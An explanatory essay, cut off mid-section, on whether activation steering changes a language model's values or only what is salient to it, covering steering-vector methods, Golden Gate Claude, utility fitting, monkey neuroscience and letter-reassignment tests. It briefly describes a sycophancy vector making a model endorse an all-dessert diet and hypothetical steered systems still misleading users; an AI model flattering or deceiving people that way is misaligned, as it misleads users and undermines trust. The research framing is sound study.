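# Can activation steering change an AI system's values, or only what is salient to it?

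## What activation steering does and the rival readings of its effects

Activation steering changes how a neural network behaves while it runs, without changing its weights, the numbers set during training. A network turns each input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. Steering adds another list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations at one of those layers. This can make a language model's output more agreeable, angrier, or more likely to mention weddings. Researchers have worked on such methods since about 2020, partly to learn what networks represent and partly to push AI systems towards behaviour that people consider safe, such as honesty. Steering clearly affects a network's behaviour, but what it changes to produce those effects is much less clear.

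The best-known example of activation steering ran for one day in May 2024. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had found a pattern in the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet that appears when the model processes a mention or a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Its researchers amplified that pattern and put the resulting model online. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) describes the effects. When a user asked how to spend ten dollars, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that couldn't wait to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. When users asked what it imagined it looked like, it usually said that it looked like the bridge. Willison's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) reports asking the model to name a pet pelican and getting "Golden Gate" as the first suggestion.

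These answers don't settle whether the model wanted anything. A person who talked like that would seem obsessed, and obsession often involves wanting, but people also dwell on things they dread. The answers also suggest different things. The advice about the toll looks like a preference about how to spend money, the love story looks like a topic the model keeps returning to, and the self-description is, on its face, a false belief. The model never had to give anything up for the bridge in these exchanges, and wanting usually shows in such choices.

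### How steering works

Language models of this kind are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector. In each layer, an attention step moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward step processes each position separately. The layer adds its results to the running vector, called the residual stream, instead of replacing it. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a probability for each possible next token. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-2-XL, an older model, for many of its experiments. Its stream is 1,600 numbers long at each position. All later layers can use whatever is added to the stream at layer 6, so a single addition can change a whole answer.

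The usual procedure goes like this:

1. Run the model on two sets of inputs that differ in some property, and record the activations at a chosen layer.
2. Average each set and subtract one mean from the other. The difference is the steering vector, v.
3. Multiply v by a number α, the steering strength.
4. Add the result to the residual stream h at the chosen layer and token positions while the model handles a new input.

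The last two steps amount to one formula:

h' = h + αv

Suppose the residual stream held two numbers instead of thousands. Two passages with an honest speaker produce the activations (4, 1) and (2, 3), with mean (3, 2). Two passages with a dishonest speaker produce (1, 2) and (1, 0), with mean (1, 1). The steering vector v is the first mean minus the second, or (2, 1). If a new prompt puts the model in the state h = (1, 3), steering with strength α = 2 changes the state to (1, 3) + 2 × (2, 1) = (5, 5). The remaining layers then process (5, 5) as though the earlier layers had computed it. A negative strength moves the state in the opposite direction, so α = −1 gives (−1, 2).

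Methods for computing steering vectors differ mostly in the source of the contrasting activations. Turner and colleagues needed only one pair of prompts. They subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love", and adding the resulting vector made the model complete "I hate you because" with a declaration of affection. When they added a "weddings" vector at the most effective layer, more than 90% of GPT-2-XL's completions contained wedding words, compared with about 2% without it.

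Because one pair is a noisy sample, contrastive activation addition averages over hundreds of pairs. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method. Each pair is the same multiple-choice question with a different answer letter at the end, one letter standing for the behaviour and the other for its opposite. The vector is the mean difference in activations at the position of that letter, and the researchers add it at every position after the user's prompt. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, a strength of 1 raised the average probability of the "corrigible" answer (the one that accepts changes people want to make to the system) from 0.57 to 0.83 on held-out questions. Sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, barely changed, going from 0.63 to 0.60. The sycophancy vector could have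 more effect on free text. Adding it at layer 13 of the smaller 7-billion-parameter model made the model call a diet of nothing but dessert a great idea, and subtracting it brought a warning about sugar and fat.

Newer methods often use instructions. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) takes five system prompts (standing instructions that come before the conversation) that elicit a behaviour and five negative ones, and pairs them with 20 questions. It then averages the activations over the tokens of the model's responses for each set of prompts and subtracts one average from the other.

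These details affect what a vector can be said to change, because subtraction cancels whatever the two sets of inputs share and keeps everything else. If the honest responses came from a model told to be honest, the vector may represent honesty, the state of having received that instruction, or just the vocabulary of frank people. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, raise a similar concern about multiple-choice vectors, where a gain might reflect the intended judgment or merely the answer letter assigned to it.

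Stronger steering does not reliably produce more of the target behaviour. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and found that, as strength increased, the target trait rose, peaked and then declined, while coherence fell throughout. Some vectors barely work at any strength, and it is hard to predict which. Bas and Novak found no relation between the size of the difference between the two sets and the success of steering (a correlation of −0.045). Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found a strong correlation, 0.76, across six models and 38 datasets. These results probably conflict less than they appear to, because Bhattarai and Alhanai divide the squared size of the difference by the scatter within each set and measure shifts on multiple-choice questions,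 whereas Bas and Novak had another model rate free text.

### Vectors without a contrast, and vectors without a meaning

The bridge pattern did not come from contrasting inputs. It came from a sparse autoencoder, a second and much simpler network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large stock of directions, using only a few at a time. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of these on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million directions, and on average fewer than 300 were active on any one token. The autoencoder approximates each state as

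h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction (a "latent" or "feature") and each f is how active that direction is at the moment. To steer, one can simply use a single d as the vector v. Templeton and colleagues used a variant called clamping, which holds f at a chosen level, so that the amount added depends on how active the feature already was.

Autoencoder features are attractive because nobody has to think of the right contrast beforehand. But people name these features afterwards, largely by reading the passages on which they are active. This shows what activates a feature, but not how it affects the model's behaviour, which Templeton and colleagues test separately. The features have a mixed record as a means of control. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on two Gemma 2 models and found that autoencoder features steered less well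 than plain differences in means, and that prompting beat every steering method tested.

Adding any large vector to the middle of a network will disturb it, so a change in behaviour doesn't yet show that the vector's direction mattered. The basic control is a random vector of the same length. Suppose the later layers of the two-number model score how strongly to favour a candid reply over a flattering one by taking half the first number plus a quarter of the second, minus 2.25. The unsteered state (1, 3) scores −1, and the steered state (5, 5) scores 1.5. The vector (−1, 2) has the same length as v, and adding it at the same strength moves the state just as far, to (−1, 7), but leaves the score at −1. In two dimensions, a vector has to be hand-picked to leave the score unchanged, but in 1,600 dimensions a random vector is nearly perpendicular to almost any direction chosen in advance (the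 typical cosine is about 0.025).

Real networks behave roughly this way. Turner and colleagues built a vector from "Anger" minus "Calm" and compared it with random vectors. Random vectors as long as the anger vector at strength 1 left the completions looking ordinary. Those ten times as long shifted the output noticeably, though it stayed coherent. Random vectors changed the overall next-token probabilities *more* than the anger vector did, so the comparison should measure change in the particular behaviour rather than total change in probabilities. The contrast was very clear in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026), where a "preference vector" moved the chance of choosing a given task from about 1% to about 99%, and a random direction at matched magnitude had no effect.

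The control excludes mere disruption, and that is all it excludes. A weddings vector can pass it as easily as an honesty vector can.

### Turning choices into utilities

To say that steering changed what a model prefers, researchers need some measure of preference. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, show a model two possible states of the world, ask which it would prefer, and allow only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeat each question with the options in both orders, since models can favour a position, and then fit a number to each outcome so that differences between the numbers predict the choices. That number is the outcome's utility. In the simplest version, the Bradley–Terry model,

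P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B)))

The scores from the two-number model can be read as the gap u_A − u_B, where A is the candid reply and B the flattering one. The model picks the candid reply 27% of the time at a gap of −1 and 82% of the time at a gap of 1.5. Equal utilities give 50%, and adding ten to every utility changes nothing, because only differences enter the formula. To fit the utilities, a program searches for the values that make the observed choices most probable, and the researcher then checks them against choices the program hasn't seen.

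Mazeika and colleagues use a close variant of the formula, based on the bell curve, that gives each outcome an average utility and a spread. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) adds a chance that the model chooses at random when a choice is hard. The fits are good. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average across seven models, although the paper is about a gap between such utilities and behaviour.

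Steering fits this picture. Rearranging the formula shows that the utility gap equals the log-odds of choosing A, log(P / (1 − P)). If the later layers compute that gap as a weighted sum of the activations, then adding αv changes it by α times a constant, so the log-odds should rise linearly with the steering strength α. *Why Steering Works* (2026) finds roughly this in real models, up to a point where the relationship stops being linear and the effect breaks down.

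The honesty vector raised the utility of candour by 2.5, where a utility is whatever number predicts the model's choices. Anything that makes the candid reply more frequent will raise that number, including causes unrelated to caring about candour. Mazeika and colleagues conclude from the coherence of these utilities, which increases with model size, that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". Coherent choices are some evidence for that, but they don't show which part of the system produced the coherence, or what a vector altered when the choices changed.

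### One candid reply, five explanations

Suppose a user sends an assistant the manuscript of a first novel and asks whether it is ready for literary agents. Without steering, the assistant's reply is usually warm and vague. With an honesty vector added, it usually replies that the middle third drags and the book needs another draft. Did the vector change the assistant's values, or only what was salient to it?

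Perhaps the faults just stand out more. Salience is how readily something draws a system's processing, whether or not the system favours it. A vector could make the gap between the truth and the pleasant answer harder to overlook without making the truth more attractive. That could be enough to make an already helpful assistant candid, but it might make one disposed to deceive less candid, just as a con artist who keeps thinking of the truth may lie more carefully.

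The vector may instead work through vocabulary. Models learn associations, in which one item makes another more likely to appear, with no goal involved. If the vector raises the probability of "honestly" or "to be frank", criticism will tend to follow, because it usually does in human writing. The assistant would then produce candour much as Golden Gate Claude produced mentions of the bridge, and it might be just as blunt about a flawless manuscript.

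Steering may instead change what the assistant believes about its situation. It may treat the request as coming from an editor who asked for a tough report, or think the book is worse than it is. Its dispositions towards editors and nervous first-time authors stay the same, but it may now think it is answering an editor. In 2023, researchers were able to steer a maze-solving agent to act as if the cheese in the maze were not there. Clearly stating the facts might correct the assistant's belief, unless the steering vector is strong enough to override the statement.

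If the steered assistant notices the same faults, has the same picture of the user and isn't pulled towards particular words, but still picks the candid reply where it used to pick the flattering one, its preference has changed. A preference is a disposition to choose one option over another when both are available. Every explanation so far involves a new preference in a thin sense, since the choices did change. The more interesting claim is that the disposition is towards the option itself, so it persists when the replies are reworded or put in a different order and any mistakes about the user are corrected. Even then, the preference could be very narrow, applying only to candour about novels.

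A value is a general and fairly stable standard that organises many preferences and that its holder treats as justifying them. An assistant that had come to value honesty would admit mistakes it made in a spreadsheet, refuse to pad a reference letter, and give bad news to a customer who was threatening to leave, and it would treat honesty as the reason in each case. Even a thousand candid replies about novels would be weak evidence that an assistant values honesty, because they cover only one kind of situation.

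These explanations can be true together. Someone who comes to value honesty will probably also notice dishonesty more, so evidence of heightened salience isn't evidence against a change of value, though it doesn't establish one either. There is also a theoretical reason to take the more ambitious explanations seriously. Turner and colleagues suggest that a model's goal at a given moment depends more on its short-lived activations than on its weights, which hold skills and a mixture of possible goals. If so, steering acts where a goal becomes active. But they offer this as an intuition, and their experiments with weddings and anger don't test it.

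The explanations matter for safety because they imply different behaviour in untested situations. If steering works through a learned association with frank language, the system could still mislead people in a frank tone. If the vector changes what the assistant takes its situation to be, whoever writes the next prompt can supply a different situation. A narrow preference covers the cases the developer tested and perhaps similar ones. Only a value would give much reason to expect honesty in an unfamiliar setting where deception would be advantageous. An association may be enough for a company that just wants fewer flattering book reports, provided it holds up on book reports. But Templeton and colleagues, who found features for lying and deception in Claude 3 Sonnet, warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. If turning down such a feature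 reduces talk of lying, any of the three could have changed.

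## Salience: noticing a thing more without wanting it more

The mildest explanation of the candid reply to the novelist is that steering made the book's faults stand out to the model. A person who is afraid of spiders will notice one before anyone else does, without wanting it there. But people also notice what they want, so it is easy to mistake a change in what someone notices for a change in what they favour. Neuroscientists faced this problem when they studied monkeys choosing between rewards, and their solution should also work for steered models.

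### What makes something salient

In *The Ethics of Attention*, the philosopher Sebastian Watzl describes attention as the activity of ordering what is going on in one's mind by priority. Someone at a concert may be hearing the drums and a guitar solo, seeing the audience, and half-planning a friend's birthday. If they listen hard to the drums, they put hearing the drums first. People partly control the order by choosing what to focus on. Salience affects the order passively. It is the degree to which something commands priority, whatever the person would choose. A phone that beeps in a cinema is salient even to someone trying to ignore it.

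The ranking can change while the items in it stay the same. Watzl's *Structures of the Mind* gives the example of a reader who stops organising what they see around the text and starts organising it around the colour of the window. His *Earthworms, Google servers, and an important kind of freedom* argues that attention therefore lets an animal change its behaviour on the spot without changing its beliefs or desires. A bumblebee tells flower colours apart more finely when it can expect a lot of nectar, and less finely when a spider is nearby. If steering works similarly, a model could behave quite differently while still favouring the same things.

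In *Salience and what matters*, Archer calls this notion of salience the minimal account, on which a thing is salient to the extent that it elicits attention. Archer argues that the account can't explain why people criticise each other for what they notice. In one example, someone on a blind date is so taken with their date's looks that they don't notice the date's rudeness to the waiter. A friend might call them shallow, which would be odd if salience simply happened to people. Archer proposes that in cases like this, to find something salient is to judge that it matters in the situation, and that this judgment comes from the person's wider outlook.

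Archer doesn't claim that all salience is like that. If it were, there would be much less reason to ask whether steering changes values or only salience. Archer discusses two difficult cases. A fire alarm captures the attention of people who know it is a test. A parent with obsessive-compulsive disorder may be unable to follow their child's account of the school day because they can't stop thinking about their unwashed hands, even though they understand that the child matters more. Archer leaves open whether these are salience in a thinner sense or not salience at all. An added vector seems closer to the fire alarm than to the blind date, because a researcher adds it from outside and it affects the model regardless of the model's standing dispositions.

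Even in the blind date example, judging that something matters is different from favouring it. A snake on the path matters a great deal to a hiker, but the hiker doesn't want it there. On either account of salience, then, knowing that something is salient to a system doesn't tell you whether the system is for or against it. The thin account, on which salience is just a tendency to draw processing, suits language models better because Archer's richer account typically involves conscious awareness.

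In people, salience is still good evidence about values. Watzl points out that knowing only what someone pays attention to would tell you a lot about their character and what they care about. Some philosophers, including T. M. Scanlon, even treat attention as part of desire. But inferring values from attention relies on the person's own concerns having shaped what they notice. A loud advertisement gets the attention of viewers who have no interest in the product. When a researcher makes a topic salient by adding a vector, the model's repeated return to that topic is no better evidence of its values than those viewers' attention is of theirs.

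### The attention inside a transformer

The computation called "attention" in a transformer has little to do with any of this beyond the name. At each token position, the model computes a query vector q, and for every position it can read from, a key vector k and a third vector v, which engineers call a "value" (also a coincidence of naming). The weight on position j is

w_j = exp(q·k_j / √d) / Σ_i exp(q·k_i / √d)

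where d is the length of the query vector. The output is the weighted sum of the v's. A large weight means that one unit, out of many in that layer, is copying a lot of information from position j. That position may hold a comma. Many of these units put most of their weight on the first token of a text almost regardless of what it is.

A topic can also be highly salient when the prompt contains no token about it that could receive attention weight. Golden Gate Claude brought up the bridge in reply to questions that never mentioned it. Steering does change attention weights in later layers, since the model computes queries and keys from the residual stream, and this may be one way a vector makes something salient. But large attention weights are a poor measure of salience. A better measure is what the system does with the topic, especially how its choices change.

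### The valence test

Suppose a system chooses between an option with utility u and a neutral alternative, such as doing nothing, with utility 0. The utility gap in the Bradley–Terry formula is then u.

The effect of extra attention depends on how attention enters a decision. Psychologists often use a model called attentional drift diffusion, which treats a choice as a build-up of evidence about the options, with an option counting for more while the chooser is looking at it. *The Attentional Drift Diffusion Model of Simple Perceptual Decision-Making* finds that it gives a reasonable account of how looking relates to choices and response times, at least in a visual judgment task. On this picture, a longer look at a tasty snack adds more evidence in its favour, and a longer look at a revolting one adds more evidence against it. Amplified attention multiplies the utility that is already there:

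u' = a·u, with a greater than 1

Making the system value the option more adds to its utility instead:

u' = u + b, with b greater than 0

At +2, the system chooses a liked option 88% of the time. Multiplying by 1.5 and adding 1 both give +3, which raises the figure to 95%, so an experiment that uses only liked options can't distinguish the two changes. A disliked option can. At −2, the system chooses it 12% of the time. Multiplying by 1.5 gives −3 and lowers the figure to 5%, while adding 1 gives −1 and raises it to 27%.

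In the valence test, researchers steer a system towards something it dislikes, such as a task that a language model usually turns down, and see whether the system chooses it more or less often. The arithmetic is simple, but the test can go wrong in several ways.

A vector may both amplify the system's attention to an option, which multiplies its utility, and make the system want it more, which adds to its utility. If the vector multiplies utility by 1.5 and then adds 1, an option at −2 goes to −3 and back to −2, so an experimenter who tested only that option would see no effect. It is safer to test options across the whole range and plot their steered utilities against their unsteered ones. The slope of the line estimates the multiplier, a, and its height at zero estimates the added amount, b. Neutral options are especially useful because amplified attention leaves them at 0, where the system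 chooses them half the time, while adding 1 raises that to 73%.

The neutral alternative also has to be properly neutral. Fitted utilities fix only the differences between options, so the fitting procedure can put zero anywhere. Suppose A has a utility of 2 and B has 3, so that the system picks A 27% of the time. Multiplying A's utility by 1.5 makes the two equal, and the system picks A half the time. Subtracting 5 from both original utilities wouldn't change the unsteered choices, but the same multiplication would then move A from −3 to −4.5 while B stayed at −2, and the system would pick A only 8% of the time. The choice of zero therefore determines whether the multiplication makes A more or less likely to be picked. To know which options a model dislikes, an experimenter needs something to anchor the scale, such as the chance to do neither.

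Most options also have both good and bad features, and a vector may draw attention to only one of them. Suppose the assistant's utility for a candid reply to the novelist is +3 for being truthful and −5 for causing hurt, which totals −2. If a vector makes only truthfulness 1.5 times as salient, the total becomes 4.5 − 5 = −0.5, and the probability of the candid reply rises from 12% to 38%. Valuing truth more could produce the same change, but here the assistant has only paid more attention to something it already cared about. A better test of an honesty vector would include situations where truth counts against an option, such as a bluffing game. If the vector only amplifies attention to truth, it should make truthful moves rarer there.

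Finally, a vector might make a model more decisive in general, spreading out all its utilities and making every choice more lopsided. For choices about the steered topic, this gives the same pattern as extra attention to that topic. Choices unrelated to the topic should reveal general decisiveness, since they would become more lopsided too.

### Winning just by standing out

The valence test assumes that attention affects choice by amplifying the value a person already places on an option. But people might also choose an option simply because it comes to mind first. *The Art of Influencing Consumer Choices*, a review of consumer research, describes experiments in which the colour and brightness of a package led people under time pressure to choose the product they liked least. Attention may still have amplified value in those experiments, because people can mildly like their least favourite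 snack, and enough attention could multiply a mild liking past a stronger one. Prominence alone, by contrast, would make people more likely to choose even a snack they found disgusting.

This could happen in a language model because it chooses an option by producing the tokens that name it. If a vector makes the model more likely to mention the bridge, it will probably also make "the bridge" a more likely answer to almost any question where that answer would fit. The vector adds a fixed amount, say 1, to the option's log-odds, whatever the option is worth. The disliked option then rises from 12% to 27%, just as it would if the model had come to value it more, so the valence test gives the wrong result.

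Asking a model which option to reject, as well as which to choose, can help separate salience from value. The psychologist Eldar Shafir compared these two questions in 1993. In one of his problems, people decided a custody case between an unremarkable parent and a parent with striking strengths and striking drawbacks. Most people chose the second parent when asked whom to award custody to, and also when asked whom to deny it to. Shafir proposed that people look for strengths when they choose and for flaws when they reject. Larger replications later failed to find the pattern, so it may not be a real feature of human choice. The pair of questions is still a good check on steering, because steering that only makes an option stand out should make the model pick it more often under both questions, while steering that makes the model value the option more should make the model reject it less often.

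If the system values the disliked option more, it should reject that option less often, with the figure falling from 88% to 73%. If the option merely stands out, it should gain from being prominent under the reject question too. The case for naming it there starts at +2, the bonus takes it to +3, and the system rejects it 95% of the time. The system would now be choosing the option more and rejecting it more. Putting the two tests together gives a different pattern for each explanation:

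| What steering does | Chooses the liked option | Chooses the disliked option | Rejects the disliked option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88% | 12% | 88% |
| Amplifies attention (×1.5) | 95% | 5% | 95% |
| Adds value (+1) | 95% | 27% | 73% |
| Adds bare prominence (+1) | 95% | 27% | 95% |

An experimenter would also need to ask the unsteered model both questions. The rates at which it chooses and rejects an option should add up to 100%, and if they don't, the model may just be bad at answering questions about rejection.

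### What longer looking does to people's choices

People are useful subjects for these tests because experimenters can change what they look at without giving them any new reason to like it. *The Art of Influencing Consumer Choices* reports that people become 6 to 11% more likely to choose an item if they see it for 900 milliseconds instead of 300. The review concludes that people are biased towards what they have looked at longest, rather than what they prefer. A valence test also needs items that people dislike, which Armel, Beaumel and Rangel included in 2008. Looking longer at a disliked food made people less likely to choose it. This is the result we would expect if attention multiplies an item's value, and it counts against bare prominence as the main explanation, at least for simple choices about food.

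Attention can also shift moral judgments. In one procedure, an eye-tracker follows a person's gaze, and the options vanish once the person has looked at one for at least 800 milliseconds and the other for at least 200. The person must then answer. *The Attentional Drift Diffusion Model of Simple Perceptual Decision-Making* notes that earlier researchers had shifted people's choices on a moral task this way. Those people probably didn't acquire new moral standards so quickly. Likewise, a steered model may answer moral questions differently while keeping the same standards.

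These effects have limits. *Exploiting the dynamics of gaze to modulate the evaluation of risky prospects* describes an experiment that timed the prompt to choose according to where people were looking, in order to favor either a safe or a risky option. People took fewer risks when the timing was meant to favor the safe option than when it was meant to favor the risky one, but they still responded strongly to how much each option was worth on average. Attention changed some of their choices without replacing their preferences. Steering may not have the same limit, because a vector can have a much larger effect than gaze does.

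### Separating the two in monkeys

When an experiment includes only good outcomes, researchers can mistake salience for value, as some brain recordings show. The lateral intraparietal area (LIP), towards the back of the brain, helps to direct attention and eye movements, and each of its neurons responds to a particular part of the visual field. When monkeys chose between rewards by moving their eyes, LIP neurons fired in proportion to the reward that each movement would bring. Many researchers concluded that LIP represents the value of possible actions and that monkeys make their decisions there. But a bigger reward also attracts more attention, and these experiments did not separate the effect of value from that of attention.

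Marvin Leathers and Carl Olson separated value from salience in 2012 by adding penalties. Leathers (2015), in *Representation of Value and Salience in the Primate Brain*, describes the experiment in full. On each trial, a monkey saw two pictures, one on the left and one on the right. Each picture stood for a large drink of water, a small drink, a short penalty or a long one. The monkey later chose by moving its eyes to one side. The penalty was having to keep staring at the chosen spot, for either one second or eight in one monkey's case. The two monkeys understood the task very well, and when they had to choose between a reward and a penalty, they chose the reward more than 99% of the time.

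Leathers and Olson recorded from 67 neurons in the first quarter-second after the pictures appeared. The neurons fired 21% more for a picture that meant a large reward than for one that meant a small reward, and 31% more for a picture that meant a long penalty than for one that meant a short penalty. If their firing had reflected value, they should have fired less for the long penalty. They fired strongly for it even when the monkey then chose the other side.

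Some pictures might have been more striking to look at than others, so the experimenters gave them different meanings for the two monkeys. Pictures that meant a long penalty for one meant a small reward for the other, and in each monkey the neurons fired more for whichever pictures meant the long penalty. It is less certain that the same individual neurons respond to both kinds of outcome, because the sizes of the two effects were correlated across neurons in only one monkey.

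Carnegie Mellon University's *Look Here!* (2012) compares this to walking down a busy street. A $20 bill and a snake both catch your eye, and other parts of the brain determine whether you pick it up or swerve. Leathers later looked for such a part by recording from 50 neurons in the amygdala, a region that handles emotional meaning, while monkeys did almost the same task. These neurons fired more for larger rewards and *less* for larger penalties, as neurons that track value should. The contrast with LIP shows that the task can distinguish value from salience. If every brain region had responded to penalties as LIP did, one might suspect that the task couldn't detect value.

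A second experiment supported a similar conclusion without using penalties. Leathers used pictures that looked almost identical, although one meant a large reward and the other meant no reward. The similarity kept the better picture from attracting attention faster, but the monkeys still chose it over a small, certain reward nearly every time. The early effect of reward disappeared in LIP but remained in the amygdala.

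Some defenders of the value theory argued that Leathers and Olson had recorded from the wrong kind of LIP neurons, and pointed to activity later in the trial. Leathers replied that the theory was about early firing in neurons of this kind, and that the critics didn't dispute the response to penalties. That seems a fair reply about the early signal, but it leaves open what LIP does later in a decision.

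### Value and salience in the human brain

The division is less clear in people. *Disentangling neural representations of value and salience in the human brain* (2014) reports brain scans of people predicting pleasant and unpleasant outcomes. Value and salience each affected how quickly people responded, and the two effects were independent and additive. Both also appeared in the parietal cortex, the larger region that contains LIP in monkeys, with value in the upper part and salience in the lower part. So the earlier researchers may have been right to find value there.

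The scans also picked up value in the orbitofrontal cortex, behind the eyes, where the patterns for pleasant and unpleasant outcomes were similar enough to suggest a single scale from bad to good. An evaluative representation requires such a scale, because it is an internal state that encodes how favourable a thing is to the system rather than what the thing is like. Researchers could look for the same property in a language model by checking whether its activations shift one way along a direction for things the model favours and the opposite way for things it avoids.

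*Impact of appetitive and aversive outcomes on brain responses* describes another experiment, in which Litt and colleagues showed people foods they strongly liked, strongly disliked or felt less strongly about, and asked whether they would eat each one after the scan. Participants ate some of the food, so their answers had consequences. The orbitofrontal cortex again tracked value, while several other areas responded most to foods that people strongly liked or strongly disliked. The ventral striatum, a deep region with a large role in motivation, showed some of both patterns.

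Scans and recordings can't show what would happen if someone amplified one of these signals. Steering intervenes on the system, so the looking experiments are a closer comparison. Over time, though, attention can change value. In *A computational account of threat-related attentional bias*, Wise, Michely and colleagues (2019) had people learn which of several stimuli predicted something unpleasant. People looked more at the stimuli they had learned to regard as threatening, and looking at a stimulus in turn raised their estimate of its threat. Steering by itself doesn't change a model's weights, so it doesn't produce this kind of lasting learning, but it might if a developer later trained the model on what it wrote while steered.

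### Incentive salience

The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson have described a process, incentive salience, that is hard to classify as either noticing or wanting. They argue that when a cue has come to predict a reward, the brain chemical dopamine makes the cue grab the animal's attention and also makes the animal go after it. Some rats will approach and gnaw a lever whose appearance signals food, although the food arrives whether or not they touch it. Leathers cautions that "salience" here refers to a cue's control over behaviour, which needn't involve capturing attention.

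Berridge and Robinson distinguish this kind of wanting from liking. Rats that have lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain stop seeking food and will starve without help, but their faces still show the usual signs of pleasure when an experimenter puts sugar on their tongues. The reverse seems to happen in addiction, where the sight of a drug can trigger stronger and stronger wanting while the drug itself becomes no more enjoyable.

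If a steering vector did something similar, it would make the target more noticeable and more sought after in one step. The valence test would probably classify this as added value, since the system would choose the target more often even if it had disliked it before. That classification would be right that the system is more drawn to the target, but it wouldn't show whether the system enjoys the target or judges it to be good. The choose-or-reject check could also mislead. Someone with an addiction may take the drug whenever it is offered and also name it as the thing they would most like to be rid of. By this check, the drug would look merely prominent to them, although in one ordinary sense they clearly want it.

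## Association: favouring a word, letter or topic

Steering might raise the probability of certain outputs without changing how the model weighs the options. Similarly, a quiz contestant who has been humming a song about Paris may blurt out "Paris" when asked for the capital of Italy, because of a learned association rather than a change of mind about Italy.

Salience differs from association because it affects what the system processes. Making a novel's faults more salient can change an assistant's verdict on the novel, whereas making the word "fault" more likely will tend to make the assistant write it whether or not the novel has faults.

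Researchers often measure steering with multiple-choice questions, which the model answers with a single letter. The log-odds of answering C rather than A can be split into two parts:

log-odds = (u_C − u_A) + (t_C − t_A)

Here u is the utility of the option a letter currently stands for, and t is the model's tendency to write that letter whatever it stands for. As long as the letters keep their meanings, adding 3 to t_C has the same effect as adding 3 to the utility of the option labelled C. If an experimenter then reassigns the letters, the added utility moves with the option to its new letter, while the addition to t_C still applies to the letter C.

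*Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that vectors built from multiple-choice questions often steer more easily towards one answer label, A or B, depending on the dataset. Gao and colleagues later designed a test, cross-encoding evaluation, to distinguish steering towards a letter from steering towards the meaning of an answer.

### Reassigning the letters

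The main test uses NormBank, a collection of judgments about whether a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. Cooking on a boat, for example, is expected of the chef and taboo for the engineer. Gao and colleagues showed models these situations, always labelling taboo A, normal B and expected C. They built vectors from the differences in activations just before the answer, about three quarters of the way through the network. They then kept each vector fixed and changed what the letters stood for.

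The vector that points from taboo to expected could be tested on a new prompt where A means "expected", B means "taboo" and C means "normal". If the vector makes the model more inclined to judge the behaviour expected, it should raise A relative to B. This is semantic-label following. If the vector favours the letter that meant "expected" when the researchers extracted the vector, it should raise C relative to A, even though C now means "normal". This is extraction-index following, where the index is the letter's place in the sequence at extraction.

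The table gives the average change in log-odds across four models and three pairs of labels, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length.

| What A, B and C stand for | Letter effect | Meaning effect |
|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
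| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

The letter effect stays at 3 or more throughout. The meaning effect shrinks under every reassignment, to almost nothing in one case and to below zero in two. In the last row, steering multiplied the odds of the old target letter, C, by about 21, while the odds of the intended judgment fell to less than 40% of what they had been. C now meant "taboo", so a vector meant to promote "expected" was promoting its opposite. The meaning effect of 2.18 in the second row is also weak evidence that the vector tracks meaning, because A still stands for "taboo" there, and a vector that merely lowers the odds of A will often appear to track meaning.

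The letters had always appeared in the same rows, so the vectors might have been favouring a row rather than a letter. Gao and colleagues therefore also shuffled the rows, and replaced A, B and C with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3. In every model the effect depended more on a label's place in its sequence than on its row, so a vector built to favour C also slightly favoured Z and 3. The effect was much weaker with the new labels, falling in Mistral from 4.7 with the original letters to 1.0 with X, Y and Z and 0.3 with digits.

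The task was hard for the models. Without steering, they judged about half of the situations correctly, when guessing would give a third. But the result held on the 309 pairs of situations that models judged correctly under all six assignments, so confusion about the new letters probably doesn't explain it.

### Which part of the vector did the work

A steering vector built this way could still change the model's judgment as well as the letter it favours. To check, Gao and colleagues calculated which small changes to the activations would most favour one letter over another. They then split each vector into a part along the directions of those changes and a part perpendicular to them.

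Suppose the vector were (0.39, 0.92) and only the first number affected which letter the later layers produced. That number would account for about 15% of the vector's squared length and all of its effect on the letter. The real vectors were close to this. The letter part had 15.4% of the squared length and kept 96.3% of the letter effect, while the remainder had 84.6% and kept 1.0%. The remainder had no strong effect on judgment either. Its meaning effect was about a third of the full vector's, which was already tiny on the probability scale used for this comparison.

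When the researchers extracted and added vectors halfway through the network, the meaning effect was larger than the letter effect, but at later layers the letter effect was larger. They also reduced the problem by averaging vectors built under all six assignments of the letters. With these averaged vectors, the meaning effect was larger in three of the four models, while the letter effect remained slightly larger in Mistral.

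A vector that doesn't favour particular letters might still favour particular words. Gao and colleagues built another vector from prompts that contained the label words but described no situations. When models answered with the words themselves, this vector raised the target word's score by 2.6, compared with 2.8 for the original vector. So even a large shift from "taboo" to "expected" may have little to do with how the model judges conduct.

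### Where letters did not win

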